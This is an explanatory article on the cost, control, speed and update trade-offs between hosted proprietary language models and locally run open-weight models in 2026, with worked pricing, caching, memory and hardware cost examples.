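# Hosted proprietary language models and locally run open-weight models: cost, control, speed and access to updates

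## The two arrangements and the options between them

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply, such as a summary, a translation or computer code. Organisations can use one in two main ways. They can pay for online access to a model that a vendor runs on its own machines and does not release, or they can download a model that its developer has published and run it on their own machines.

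A hospital might want a summary of a patient's file whenever the patient moves from one ward to another. Under the hosted arrangement, it contracts with a vendor such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The hospital's record system sends each file to the vendor's data centre, where the model runs and returns a summary. The hospital buys no hardware and pays by the amount of text sent and returned. The vendor largely writes the terms on which it receives the patient records, and it decides when to retire the model and offer a newer one.

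Under the local arrangement, the hospital's IT department picks a published model, downloads it and installs it on a server in the building. The files stay on the hospital's network. The hospital pays for the server upfront, powers it overnight even when nobody is using it, and needs staff to keep it running. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Harman Kaur, technology chief of the software company Tanium, says the early decisions include which model to use, how to host it and which uses to start with. Iz Beltagy of the Allen Institute for AI told Kulp that heavily regulated industries, including healthcare, are one of the two groups of businesses most interested in open models, because keeping data on site matters to them. A law firm with client files faces much the same choice.

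### What a model consists of

Before a model processes a file, software splits the text into tokens, which are often short words or parts of words. Three English words make roughly four tokens, so a 6,000-word patient file is about 8,000 tokens. Vendors charge by the token, and engineers measure a model's speed in tokens per second.

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called parameters, which the developer sets by training the model on large amounts of text. People also call these numbers "weights", especially when they mean the file that holds them. Anyone who has the weights can run the model with freely available software. Other users have to send requests to someone who has them, normally through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for requests from one program to another. During a conversation, the model also keeps a working memory of the text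 it has already processed, called the KV cache, which takes up space on the machine in addition to the weights.

A model's size determines what sort of machine can hold it. That size in gigabytes is the number of parameters in billions, times the bits per parameter, divided by eight. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 27 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 16 bits each, a common format, they would fill 5,600 gigabytes. According to SemiAnalysis, Moonshot ships the model in a 4-bit format. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, put the download at 1.56 terabytes, or about 4.5 bits per parameter. Storing parameters in fewer bits, called quantisation, saves memory but can make the answers worse, because each number is less exact.

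K3 is also a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters sit in blocks called "experts", and it uses only a few of them for each token (16 of 896, according to SemiAnalysis). The developer's model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, gives 104 billion active parameters, a little under 4% of the total. This reduces the arithmetic for each token but not the memory required, because the next token may need any of the other experts and the machine has to keep them all ready.

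### Open weights, open source and licences

People often call downloadable models "open source", but the term is wrong for most of them. According to Lambert's *Open Language Models* (2026), anyone can download and run an open-weight model, while an open-source model also comes with its training data and code, so that others can study or rebuild it. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) checked sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

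Some models are fully open. Lambert lists Olmo 3 (November 2025) from the Allen Institute for AI, and Mozilla describes a Swiss public consortium that released the weights, data and training code of a national model. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra falls between fully open models and those released with only their weights. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that Nvidia published training data and recipes along with the weights, but Lambert notes that the Nemotron releases leave out some of the data. A hospital with an open-weight model can run it, adapt it and keep it for as long as it likes. But it usually can't look up which texts the model was trained on, so it has to find the model's weak spots by testing.

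A download also comes with a licence, and licences vary a good deal. Lambert sorts them into permissive ones, which let the user modify, sell and redistribute the model as long as the notice stays attached, and custom ones with further conditions:

| Type of licence | Typical terms | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permissive | MIT | DeepSeek, GLM-5.2 |
| Permissive | Apache 2.0 | Qwen, gpt-oss, Gemma 4 |
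| Custom: revenue gate | Separate agreement above $20 million in revenue | Kimi K3, Muse Spark Open (both for companies that sell model access), MiniMax M3 |
| Custom: branding | The product must show the model's name | Llama 4; Kimi K3 for very large products |
| Custom: limits on use | The user must follow the developer's use policy | Llama, Muse, Gemma 1 to 3 |

The K3 licence, which Willison quotes, requires a company to have a contract with Moonshot if it runs a "Model as a Service" business and takes in, with its affiliates, more than $20 million over twelve months. A hospital that summarises its own files doesn't run that kind of business, but a company that wants to sell K3 by the token very likely does, and above that revenue it would need the contract first.

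Licence terms can also become looser or stricter between versions of the same model family. Google replaced its custom licence with Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4. Z.ai, another Chinese developer, released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, then added a security review for companies with revenue above $10 billion in GLM-5.3. A lawyer's approval of one version therefore doesn't cover the next. Lambert adds that much of this has never been tested in court.

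### Who holds the weights and who owns the machine

The usual contrast between "closed, in the cloud" and "open, on our own server" runs two questions together. One is who holds the weights: the vendor alone, or anyone who cares to download them. The other is who owns the machine that does the work. A customer can use an open-weight model without owning any hardware, and a great many do. (The opposite case, private weights on a customer's own machine, depends on special contracts with the vendor, and the table leaves it out.)

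| Option | Who pays for idle time | Who sees the data | Who decides on updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vendor's own API | Vendor | Vendor | Vendor |
| Proprietary model through a large cloud company | Cloud company | Cloud company, and the vendor where its terms say so | Vendor, on the cloud company's timetable |
| Open-weight model at a third-party host | Host | Host | Host, though the customer can move to another |
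| Open-weight model on rented GPUs | Customer, while the rental runs | Customer, on a machine that someone else controls physically | Customer |
| Open-weight model on owned hardware | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| Open-weight model on a laptop or phone | User, on a device bought for other work too | User | User, or the maker of the app |

GPUs, in the fourth row, are the graphics processors on which most large models run. "Idle time" matters because a machine with GPUs costs nearly as much per hour when idle as when working. A vendor or host spreads that cost over thousands of customers who are busy at different times, and charges each one only for tokens. Customers who reserve capacity in advance pay for their own idle time, even with a hosted model.

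**Proprietary models through a cloud company.** The large cloud companies resell the vendors' models, often at the vendor's own price. *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (MapleHill Labs, 2026) lists the same standard rate for OpenAI's newest large model from OpenAI, Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure. A hospital that already stores its records with one of these companies can add a model without bringing in a new supplier.

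The vendor's rules can still apply there, however. From 9 June 2026, under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the company kept prompts and outputs from its most capable models for 30 days on every platform that offered them, even for organisations with a zero-retention agreement. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) later announced a system that stores this data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, including on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms. By 23 November, enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026). The entry under "who sees the data" therefore depends on the contract and its date as well as on the row.

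**Third-party hosts.** A third-party host downloads an open-weight model, runs it on its own machines and sells access by the token. To the customer, this feels just like using a vendor's API, except that several companies can sell the same model. When Moonshot released K3's weights, Willison found seven providers already offering it on OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access, most of them at Moonshot's own price. Switching between hosts takes little work if they accept the same request format. In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Willison reached Moonshot's API with a command written for any service that follows OpenAI's format. The developer of an open-weight model often hosts it too, and the third row also describes that service.

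With **rented GPUs**, the customer hires the machine, usually by the hour, and installs the model on it. Cloud companies have made installation fairly easy. AWS's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra now available on Amazon SageMaker JumpStart*, for example, advertises one-click deployment. The customer has to run the service, which includes deciding how many machines to keep on overnight.

A single model can appear in several rows, as Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December 2026, does. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that customers can use it as a service on Bedrock, or download the weights from Hugging Face, the main website for published models, and run it on their own hardware. A hospital could try Ergo on Bedrock with invented records and later run it in its own building.

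### The main models of late 2026

Proprietary vendors tend to sell a family of models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents Astra as the model for the hardest projects and Sol as the efficient one for everyday work. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the company's top pair are the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos. A vendor that keeps the weights can set different safeguards and access rules for different customers.

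Some open-weight models are available only as hosted models for their first few weeks. Moonshot AI put Kimi K3.1 Pro on its API on 23 October and promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the weights by 4 November. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that the weights arrived on that day and that a proprietary model had reached K3.1 Pro's score about two months earlier. The other dates in the table come from *GPT‑6.2 Astra and GPT‑6.2 Sol* (Willison, 2026) for OpenAI's release, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (Stanciuc, 2026) for the French company Mistral's, and Amazon's announcement of Ergo (Amazon, 2026).

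| Model | Developer | Weights | Date | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Private | In use by 23 October 2026 | Willison |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | Private | In use by 23 October 2026 | Willison |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Private | 9 November 2026 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | OpenAI | Private | 17 November 2026 | Willison |
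| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Published | 27 July 2026 | Willison |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Published | August 2026 | Lambert |
| Mistral Large 4 | Mistral | Published | Late October 2026 | Stanciuc |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | Published | 4 November 2026 | Raschka |
| Ergo | Amazon | Published | 1 December 2026 | Amazon |

The open-weight models in the table are all large, but people can run smaller ones at home or in an office. *Open-weight models are the hottest thing in AI* (Gillin, 2026) reports that published models range from under 1 billion parameters to nearly 3 trillion. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* lists a 500-million-parameter model for document conversion, which IBM released in December 2026, and Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8-27B. By the rule given above, the IBM model needs about 1 gigabyte of memory at 16 bits per parameter, which an ordinary office computer has room for.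 Qwen3.8-27B needs about 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it fits on a well-equipped laptop with some room left for the KV cache. Small models can also run on phones. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal.

Kimi K3, at 1.56 terabytes, is too big for any single GPU, so it needs a group of GPUs working together in one or more servers, with enough power and cooling to run them. The term "local deployment" covers both this kind of setup and a model running on a laptop.

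## How a hosted model is billed

Vendors charge for hosted models mostly by the token. They quote two main prices per million tokens, one for input (everything the model reads) and a higher one for output (everything it writes). The table gives standard list prices in US dollars from Anthropic's *Pricing* and OpenAI's *Flagship models*, both as of late November 2026, and from Google's October developer price list.

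| Model | Input | Output | Storing a prompt | Re-reading a stored prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | $10 | $0.20 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $5 | $0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $10 | $2.50 | $0.10 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (prompts up to 100,000 tokens) | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.125 | $0.01 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 | $40 | $10 | $0.40 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | $2.50 | $0.10 |
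| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | Hourly fee | $0.075 |

Some of these prices are introductory. Gemini 3.8 Flash doubles in price on 1 January 2027. Google's larger Gemini 4 Argon went from $2 to $4 for input and from $10 to $20 for output on 1 December, according to Morph's *Gemini API Pricing (November 2026)* (2026). A hospital that based its 2027 budget on Google's November prices would have set aside half of what it needs.

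### Input, output and hidden reasoning

In every row of the table, an output token costs five times as much as an input token. Summarizing the 8,000-token patient file from the previous section in 500 tokens costs 8.4 cents on Fable 5.2, with 6.4 cents for the input and 2 cents for the output. The same summary costs about 2 cents on Sonnet 5.5.

That sum counts only the summary as output. Most current models first reason through the task in text that the customer may never see, and vendors charge for that text as output. Google labels this charge "Output price (including thinking tokens)" in its price list. If Fable reasons for 1,500 tokens before it writes the summary, the output costs 8 cents instead of 2 and the total rises to 14.4 cents.

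Customers can limit this with a setting for how hard the model should work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation for the September 2026 model, lists five levels from "low" to "max". It also gives a limit of 128,000 output tokens per reply, which would cost $6.40 at the model's price of $50 per million. Few replies will come near that, but it is the figure to use for a worst case.

### Prompt caching and a worked example

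A long job done by an agent costs more than a single question. An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, calling tools such as a search engine and reading what they return. The model keeps nothing between requests unless the vendor stores it, so the software resends the whole history at each step and the customer pays for it again.

Suppose an agent takes 20 steps. It starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and documents, its history grows by 2,000 tokens per step, and it writes 500 tokens each time. It reads 10,000 tokens at the first step, 12,000 at the second and 48,000 at the last, or 580,000 in all. For *n* steps, a starting context of *C* tokens and growth of *g* tokens per step, the total input is

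*n* × *C* + *g* × *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2.

Only 48,000 of those tokens are new, and the other 532,000 are repeats. Prompt caching lets the vendor keep its processed copy of the repeated part, essentially the KV cache, and charge much less for reading it again. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store a prompt for five minutes and twice the input price for an hour. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the input price for 30 minutes and 2.5 times for 12 hours.

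| | Tokens | Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, no caching | Fable 5.2, cached | GPT-6.2 Astra, cached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New input | 48,000 | $0.38 | $0.48 | $0.48 |
| Repeated input | 532,000 | $4.26 | $0.11 | $0.21 |
| Output | 10,000 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Total | | $5.04 | $0.99 | $1.09 |

Caching takes about 80% off the bill. Leaving out the storage charge would wrongly give $0.89 for Fable. Caching also slows the bill's growth. Going from 20 steps to 40 roughly doubles the cost of the cached run, to $2.05, but more than triples the cost of the uncached run, to $16.48, because the model re-reads a longer history at each added step.

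Once caching makes repeated input cheap, output makes up a larger share of the cost. If the agent also generates 1,000 hidden reasoning tokens at each step, the cached Fable run rises by $0.80, from $0.99 to $1.79.

The discount depends on timing. If the agent has built up a history of 40,000 tokens and then waits ten minutes for someone to approve its next step, a five-minute cache will have expired. Storing the history again costs 40 cents, whereas re-reading it would have cost less than one cent. For pauses like this the one-hour cache is usually cheaper, and according to Anthropic it pays for itself after two re-reads. The stored text also has to come at the start of the prompt. A hospital that summarises a different file each time can cache its standing instructions if it puts them first, but it pays the full input price for every new file.

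### Discounts for waiting and surcharges for speed

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all halve their token prices for batch work, where the customer submits many requests together and collects the answers later. Summarising 10,000 archived patient files of 8,000 tokens each, with 500 tokens of output per file, costs $210 on Sonnet 5.5 at the standard price and $105 as a batch. For single requests that can run in the background, OpenAI gives a 30% discount if it has two hours to finish and 40% if it has eight. These discounts don't suit urgent work, such as a summary for a patient who is about to move wards, but a lot of hospital paperwork can wait overnight.

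Other conditions raise the price:

| Condition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faster or priority service | 2× | 2× for fast; 3× for ultrafast, rising to 6× in March 2027 | 1.8× |
| Long prompts | Haiku 5.5: 5× above 100,000 tokens | GPT-6 Astra: 2× for input above 272,000 tokens | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 2× for input above 200,000 tokens |
| Web searches | $10 per 1,000 | $10 per 1,000 | $14 per 1,000 after 5,000 free each month |

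Anthropic's fast mode raises Fable 5.2's prices to $16 and $80 and delivers up to 2.5 times as many output tokens per second. Faster output costs more mainly because fewer customers can share the machine at once. Anthropic adds 10% to keep processing within the United States, and OpenAI adds 10% for processing in a chosen region. Anthropic's 10% applies on top of fast-mode prices, so the cached agent run on Fable costs $2.17 with both.

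The long-prompt surcharge applies to the whole request, including the part below the threshold. On Haiku 5.5, a prompt of 100,000 tokens costs 1 cent and a slightly longer one costs 5 cents. On Fable 5.2, Anthropic charges the same rate per token up to a million tokens.

Tools add tokens as well as fees. Search results count as input, and in a long conversation they count again at every later turn. The descriptions of Anthropic's browser tools alone add about 6,600 tokens to each request. Over 20 steps, that adds $1.06 to the Fable run without caching and about 9 cents with it. Agents that run on Anthropic's own managed service also cost 8 cents per hour of running time. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* says that the company charges only for requests that succeed.

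### Reserved capacity and subscriptions

Large customers don't always pay the listed price per token. Google offers enterprises "provisioned throughput", which reserves a set amount of processing for a fixed fee. This makes service and bills predictable, but a half-used reservation costs twice as much per token as a full one, as is also true of owned hardware. Anthropic and Google also give volume discounts, which Anthropic negotiates case by case, so a large buyer can treat the list price as a rough upper limit on what it will pay.

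Staff who chat or write code with a model often use a flat subscription, with a fixed fee per person and limits on use. Anthropic sells Fable 5.2 this way as well as by the token. A flat fee suits customers with heavy use because the vendor absorbs the extra cost, which is probably why vendors have been pulling back from it. *Analysis-Cheaper AI is better*, a June 2026 Reuters report by Soni, describes a shift from flat subscriptions to charging by use. Harold Byun, who runs the AI security startup BlueRock, told Soni that customers went 20% to 30% over budget right after one such change. OpenAI now publishes token rates for models used inside ChatGPT.

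### Why the price per token misleads

Comparing two models by their price per token would work if both needed the same number of tokens for the same job. They don't.

Two models with the same listed price can charge different amounts for the same text because they may use different tokenizers, the software that cuts text into tokens. Anthropic changed its tokenizer with Claude 4.7, and the new one produces about 30% more tokens from the same text. A patient file that used to be 8,000 tokens is now about 10,400, so a newer Claude model at the same listed price costs about 30% more to read it. Anthropic and OpenAI list Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at identical prices, but the two may still cost different amounts per page. The only way to find out is to run typical documents through both and compare the token counts on the bill.

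Models also differ in how much they write to reach an answer, and these gaps can be larger. Anthropic's *Claude Platform* quotes customers who compared Opus 5.5 with its predecessor, Opus 5. Box, which stores documents for companies, counted a third as many tokens with the newer model. Another customer counted 20% to 25% fewer output tokens for work of the same quality. Anthropic also cut the price per token by 20% between the two models, so Box's cost for the same work would fall by about 73%, and the other customer's output cost by 36% to 40%. These results are probably more favourable than most, because a vendor picks the testimonials on its own sales page. Even so, they vary widely, so a customer should measure its own tasks before budgeting for a saving.

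Failed attempts are billed too, so the cost of a finished job is roughly the cost of one attempt divided by the share of attempts that succeed. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and 21.3% for Opus 5.5 on the Remote Labor Index, a test made of real freelance projects. Opus costs half as much per token. If both models used the same number of tokens per project, the cost per successful project would be nearly equal, but the Opus user would have more failed work to check and discard. On an easy task that both models nearly always get right, Opus would cost about half as much.

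At the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Pricing tokens doesn't make any sense", according to CloudZero. He argued that buyers should judge the price of a completed task. The argument is convenient for a company launching an expensive model, and OpenAI still bills by the token, but it is sound advice for comparing models.

### Falling prices and dearer flagships

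The price of a given level of ability has been falling quickly. When Opus 5 came out in July 2026, Anthropic described it as close to Fable 5 "at half the price", according to eesel AI's *Claude Opus 5 pricing in 2026*. In Anthropic's comparison of its own models, the later Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.1 on every test that scores both, except for one of two measures on a test of office work. Fable 5.1 cost $10 and $50, and Opus 5.5 costs $4 and $20, so a customer who was satisfied with Fable 5.1 could switch and pay 60% less per token. Both comparisons involve a single vendor's models, so they show clearly that prices are falling but can't give a yearly rate for the whole market.

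Prices look different to a customer who always buys the newest top model. The 2025 prices below come from Anthropic's October 2025 price list and, for GPT-5, from UsagePricing, a site that tracks model prices. Each cell gives input and output prices per million tokens.

| | 2025 | November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's top model | Opus 4.1: $15 / $75 | Fable 5.2: $8 / $40 |
| Anthropic's middle model | Sonnet 4.5: $3 / $15 | Sonnet 5.5: $2 / $10 |
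| Anthropic's small model | Haiku 4.5: $1 / $5 | Haiku 5.5: $0.10 / $0.50 |
| OpenAI's flagship | GPT-5: $1.25 / $10 | GPT-6.2 Astra: $8 / $40 |

OpenAI's flagship became much more expensive between GPT-5 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Without caching, the 20-step agent run would have cost about 83 cents at GPT-5's prices, and it costs $5.04 at Astra's. Much of the rise comes from OpenAI adding a new tier above its everyday model, GPT-6.2 Sol. Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same output price as GPT-5.

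Anthropic's top price fell from $15 and $75 per million input and output tokens to $5 and $25 with Opus 4.5, and the Opus line stayed there until Opus 5. Fable then launched at a higher price of $10 and $50, which was later cut to $8 and $40. Whether Anthropic's best model costs more than it did a year ago therefore depends on the month the comparison starts from.

The tokenizer change reduces the savings from some of these price cuts. Sonnet's input price fell by a third, from $3 to $2, but the same text now uses 30% more tokens, so the real saving is about 13%. Haiku's price fell by 90%, so the tokenizer change hardly affects its saving.

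### How bills grew in 2026

Many companies' bills rose anyway, because they used far more tokens. 이 (2026), in *미 기업들, 비용 줄이려 개방형 AI모델로 돌아서*, relayed a Financial Times report of 27 September for a Korean newspaper. Its most extreme example is the dating app Tinder, whose AI spending rose from an annual rate of about $1 million in January to $10 million in July. That is equivalent to going from about $83,000 a month to $830,000 a month, an average increase of nearly 50% a month. Tinder's technology chief said the company had begun moving some requests from non-technical staff to open-weight models.

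AT&T's use grew from 8 billion to 45 billion tokens a day, according to Fierce Network's *Open models are driving AT&T’s AI ‘tokenomics’ strategy*. Soni says companies' costs have risen because tasks involve more steps, more data and longer inputs. In the agent example, too, going from 20 steps to 40 at least doubles the cost, even with caching and unchanged prices.

Uber has brought a bill like this under control. It reportedly used up its whole 2026 AI budget in four months, after staff took to coding tools faster than planned, and management capped their use. Its engineers then cut the cost per request by 34% and the cost per session by 52%, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, and total spending has been flat since March. If those figures cover the same period, Uber's staff were running about twice as many sessions for the same money. Part of the saving came from open-weight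 models run by outside services. The cheapest Chinese models cost as little as 18 cents per million tokens, compared with an average of about $4 for the leading models, according to a Citi note that Soni cites.

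## What it costs to own and maintain the hardware

An organisation that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware pays for a machine, electricity and staff time, and these costs hardly change with how many questions people ask. The buyer has to consider memory first, because a model that doesn't fit in the machine's memory won't run at a useful speed.

### Memory for the weights and the conversation

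By the earlier rule (parameters × bits ÷ 8), the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 GB at 16 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits. The KV cache grows with every token the model reads or writes. In a standard model, each token adds this many bytes:

2 × layers × KV heads × head size × bytes per value

A model processes each token in successive stages called layers. At each layer, for every KV head, it stores two lists of numbers about the token, called a key and a value, and uses them when it processes later text. The head size is the length of each list. Developers publish the number of layers, the number of KV heads and the head size in a small file alongside the weights.

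Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama models have 80 layers, 8 KV heads and a head size of 128. At 2 bytes per value, their KV cache takes up 327,680 bytes, or about 0.33 MB, per token. An 8,000-token patient file takes up 2.6 GB, and a 100,000-token conversation takes up 33 GB, almost as much as the weights at 4 bits. Each conversation needs its own cache, so ten doctors who each load an 8,000-token file at once need 26 GB in total. Storing the cache at 1 byte per value halves these memory requirements.

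The full requirement is:

weights + (cache per token × tokens per conversation × conversations at once) + working space for the software

A buyer who considers only a model's download size can end up with a machine that loads the model but runs out of memory on a long document.

### A graphics card and a desktop machine

The largest consumer graphics card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, has 32 GB of memory. A 30-billion-parameter model needs 15 GB at exactly 4 bits per parameter, but quantised files are usually slightly larger than their nominal size. At 4.5 bits, the average in Kimi K3's download, the model needs 17 GB, which leaves 15 GB free. If it has 64 layers and otherwise matches Llama's settings, each token takes 0.26 MB of cache. After a gigabyte or two for the software, the card has room for about 50,000 tokens, enough for six patient files at once. At 8 bits, the weights alone would take 30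 GB and leave almost no room for the cache.

A model of 120 billion parameters needs about 68 GB at 4.5 bits, more than two such cards can hold. It fits on a newer kind of desktop with 128 GB of "unified" memory, which the main processor and the graphics processor share. With 10 GB set aside for the operating system, about 50 GB remains for the cache, enough for about 150,000 tokens at Llama's rate. An 8-bit version would take 120 GB and leave too little room for the operating system. The memory in these desktops is slower than a graphics card's, which limits how fast they can generate text.

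### Kimi K3

Kimi K3 doesn't fit in the memory of eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, which are sold together as one server and have 1,440 GB in total, according to NVIDIA. The model's 2.8 trillion parameters would take up 1,400 GB at exactly 4 bits each, but AMD (2026) added up the sizes of the 497,220 blocks of numbers in the published files and got 1,561 GB. The experts take up 1,446 GB, including the scale factors stored with each small group of 4-bit numbers. The other parts of the model, many of which Moonshot left at 16 bits, take up the remaining 114 GB.

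Splitting the model across GPUs uses more memory in total, because some parts must be copied to every GPU. AMD calculated that each of eight GPUs would hold 205 GB of weights, compared with the 195 GB that simple division gives. Both figures exceed the 180 GB of memory on a B200.

K3's cache is much smaller than a standard model's. Only 24 of K3's 93 layers store a record of every token, and that record is compressed. The other 69 store a summary whose size stays the same however long the text gets. For a conversation of a million tokens, AMD's figure is 14.5 GB per GPU, which corresponds to 1 byte per value. At the same precision, a cache with Llama's settings would need about 170 GB for the same text. Each of the eight GPUs in AMD's layout holds its own copy of K3's cache, so the whole machine uses 116 GB.

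| Hardware | Total GPU memory | Room for K3's 1,561 GB |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 Nvidia B200 | 1,440 GB | No |
| 8 Nvidia B300 | 2,100 GB | Yes |
| 16 Nvidia H200, in two servers | 2,256 GB | Yes |
| 8 AMD MI355X | About 2,470 GB | Yes |

The B300 figure comes from NVIDIA's *DGX B300*. AMD ran K3 on eight of its own MI355X chips and checked it on 1,319 school mathematics problems. The company made no claims about speed and capped each conversation at about 16,000 tokens for this first test.

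Running Moonshot AI's K3 for a whole organisation takes more hardware than loading it. The K3 set-up guide for vLLM, a widely used free program for serving models to many users, gives eight GPUs of the newest types as the minimum and recommends several servers for real traffic. Nvidia's layouts for K3 use 16, 32 or 48 GPUs, depending on the type. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) quotes the model card, in which Moonshot recommends a "supernode configuration with 64 or more accelerators", meaning a large group of GPUs or similar chips joined by very fast links.

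The group is this large for speed, since 64 accelerators have several times the memory that K3 needs. Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, says Moonshot's advice is based on chips working more efficiently when more of them share fast links. The chips exchange intermediate results many times for every token and sit idle while they wait. Spheron, another GPU rental company, calls the advice "a footnote" and works out setups with fewer chips. A hospital with a few dozen users could probably manage with 8 or 16 suitable GPUs, while a company that serves thousands of people at once has good reason to follow Moonshot's advice.

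### Prices and the memory shortage of 2026

| Hardware | Memory | Price | Price per GB | Date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 5090 card, without a computer | 32 GB | From $6,599 | $206 | 15 November 2026 |
| GMKtec EVO-X2 desktop | 128 GB | $3,499.99 | $27 | 28 November 2026 |
| Beelink GTR9 Pro 495 desktop | 128 GB | $4,799 | $37 | 28 November 2026 |
| Microsoft Surface RTX Spark Dev Box | 128 GB | $5,999.99 | $47 | 28 November 2026 |
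| Dell Pro Precision with GB10 | 128 GB | $7,901 | $62 | 28 November 2026 |
| 64 data-centre accelerators | Depends on type | At least $2.4 million (estimate) | | 29 July 2026 |
| One rented H100 GPU | 80 GB | $3,750 to $5,000 a month | | 2026 |

The card's price comes from Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models*, and the desktop prices come from Voltgrid News' *A 128 GB AI Box Costs $3,499.99 on Strix Halo* (2026), which took them from the makers' US stores. The cheapest desktop, built around an AMD chip, costs about half as much as the graphics card alone and has four times the memory, so it is much better value for a buyer who cares more about fitting a large model than about speed. Prices also vary a lot between machines with the same amount of memory. Dell sells two 128 GB desktops with equal storage but different Nvidia chips, and their prices differ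 by only $311, so the chip explains little of the gap between Dell's prices and Microsoft's.

The only price for the largest class is a rough estimate. In *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, a column on running the "free" K3, 快刀青衣 (2026) put 64 accelerators at more than $2.4 million, or $37,500 each. The column doesn't specify the accelerator type or include a supplier's quote, and the newest types may well cost more. At the same average price, the 16 H200s that can hold K3 would cost $600,000.

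Graphics cards became much more expensive during 2026, and the RTX 5090 shows by how much:

| Date | US price of an RTX 5090 | Compared with the launch price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launch | $1,999 | 1× |
| February 2026 | About $3,500 | 1.7× |
| Late August 2026 | About $4,900 | 2.5× |
| 15 November 2026 | From $6,599 | 3.3× |

The launch and August prices come from TechSpot's *A standard RTX 5090 now costs $5,090* (2026), which put the August price 41% above February's. The February figure in the table is calculated from that percentage. In Germany, the cheapest RTX 5090 cost over €5,200 in September, against a list price of €2,099, according to TweakTown's *RTX 5090 prices in Europe have blown past €5,000* (2026).

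Other graphics cards also became more expensive. TechSpot's survey of ten countries, *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), found that cards cost 35% more than three months earlier. TechSpot recorded the lowest in-stock price for each card, so most buyers probably paid more. Bendle (2026), in *GPU prices keep surging in 2026*, blamed the rising cost of video memory. AI data centres buy memory from the same few manufacturers as graphics card and PC makers do, and can pay more. Limited supply of the RTX 5090 pushed its price up further.

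The shortage also pushed the price of a standalone RTX 5090 to at least $4,800, more than some complete PCs containing the card (Windows Central, *Standalone RTX 5090s now cost at least $4,800*). A buyer may therefore save money by getting a quote for a whole machine before pricing the parts. A hospital that set its budget in February and ordered in November would have paid nearly twice as much for the card as it had planned.

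The rental figures in the price table come from Pan's *The Build-vs-Buy LLM Infrastructure Decision Most Teams Get Wrong*, which puts the cost of renting four to eight H100s at $15,000 to $40,000 a month, or roughly $5 to $7 per GPU per hour. Renting 64 GPUs at that rate for a year would cost $2.9 million to $3.8 million, more than the estimated price of buying them. Renting makes more sense for short jobs. A hospital testing a model for a week on eight GPUs would pay about $7,000 to $9,000, though it would have no hardware to resell afterwards.

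### Electricity, cooling and spare parts

To calculate the cost of electricity, multiply the whole machine's power draw in kilowatts by the hours of use and the price per kilowatt-hour. For K3, 快刀青衣 gives nearly 45 kW for 64 cards at full load, or about 700 watts each, and adds that an ordinary home connection supplies only 8 to 12 kW. The rest of each server also uses a lot of power. NVIDIA's *HGX B200 PCF Summary* gives a limit of 1,000 watts per GPU, or 8 kW for eight, but Nvidia's complete B200 server draws up to 14.3 kW. Processors, fans and network equipment account for most of the difference. If the same ratio holds for the 64 cards, they need about 80 kW in total.

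Nearly all of that power turns into heat, which the building has to remove. An office can handle the heat from one PC, but eight or more servers need a proper machine room. Cooling might add 30% to the servers' electricity use, though this varies with the climate and the building. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, a cluster that draws 80 kW all year costs about $105,000 to power and $32,000 to cool. An estimate that counted only the cards' electricity would come to $59,000, less than half the total.

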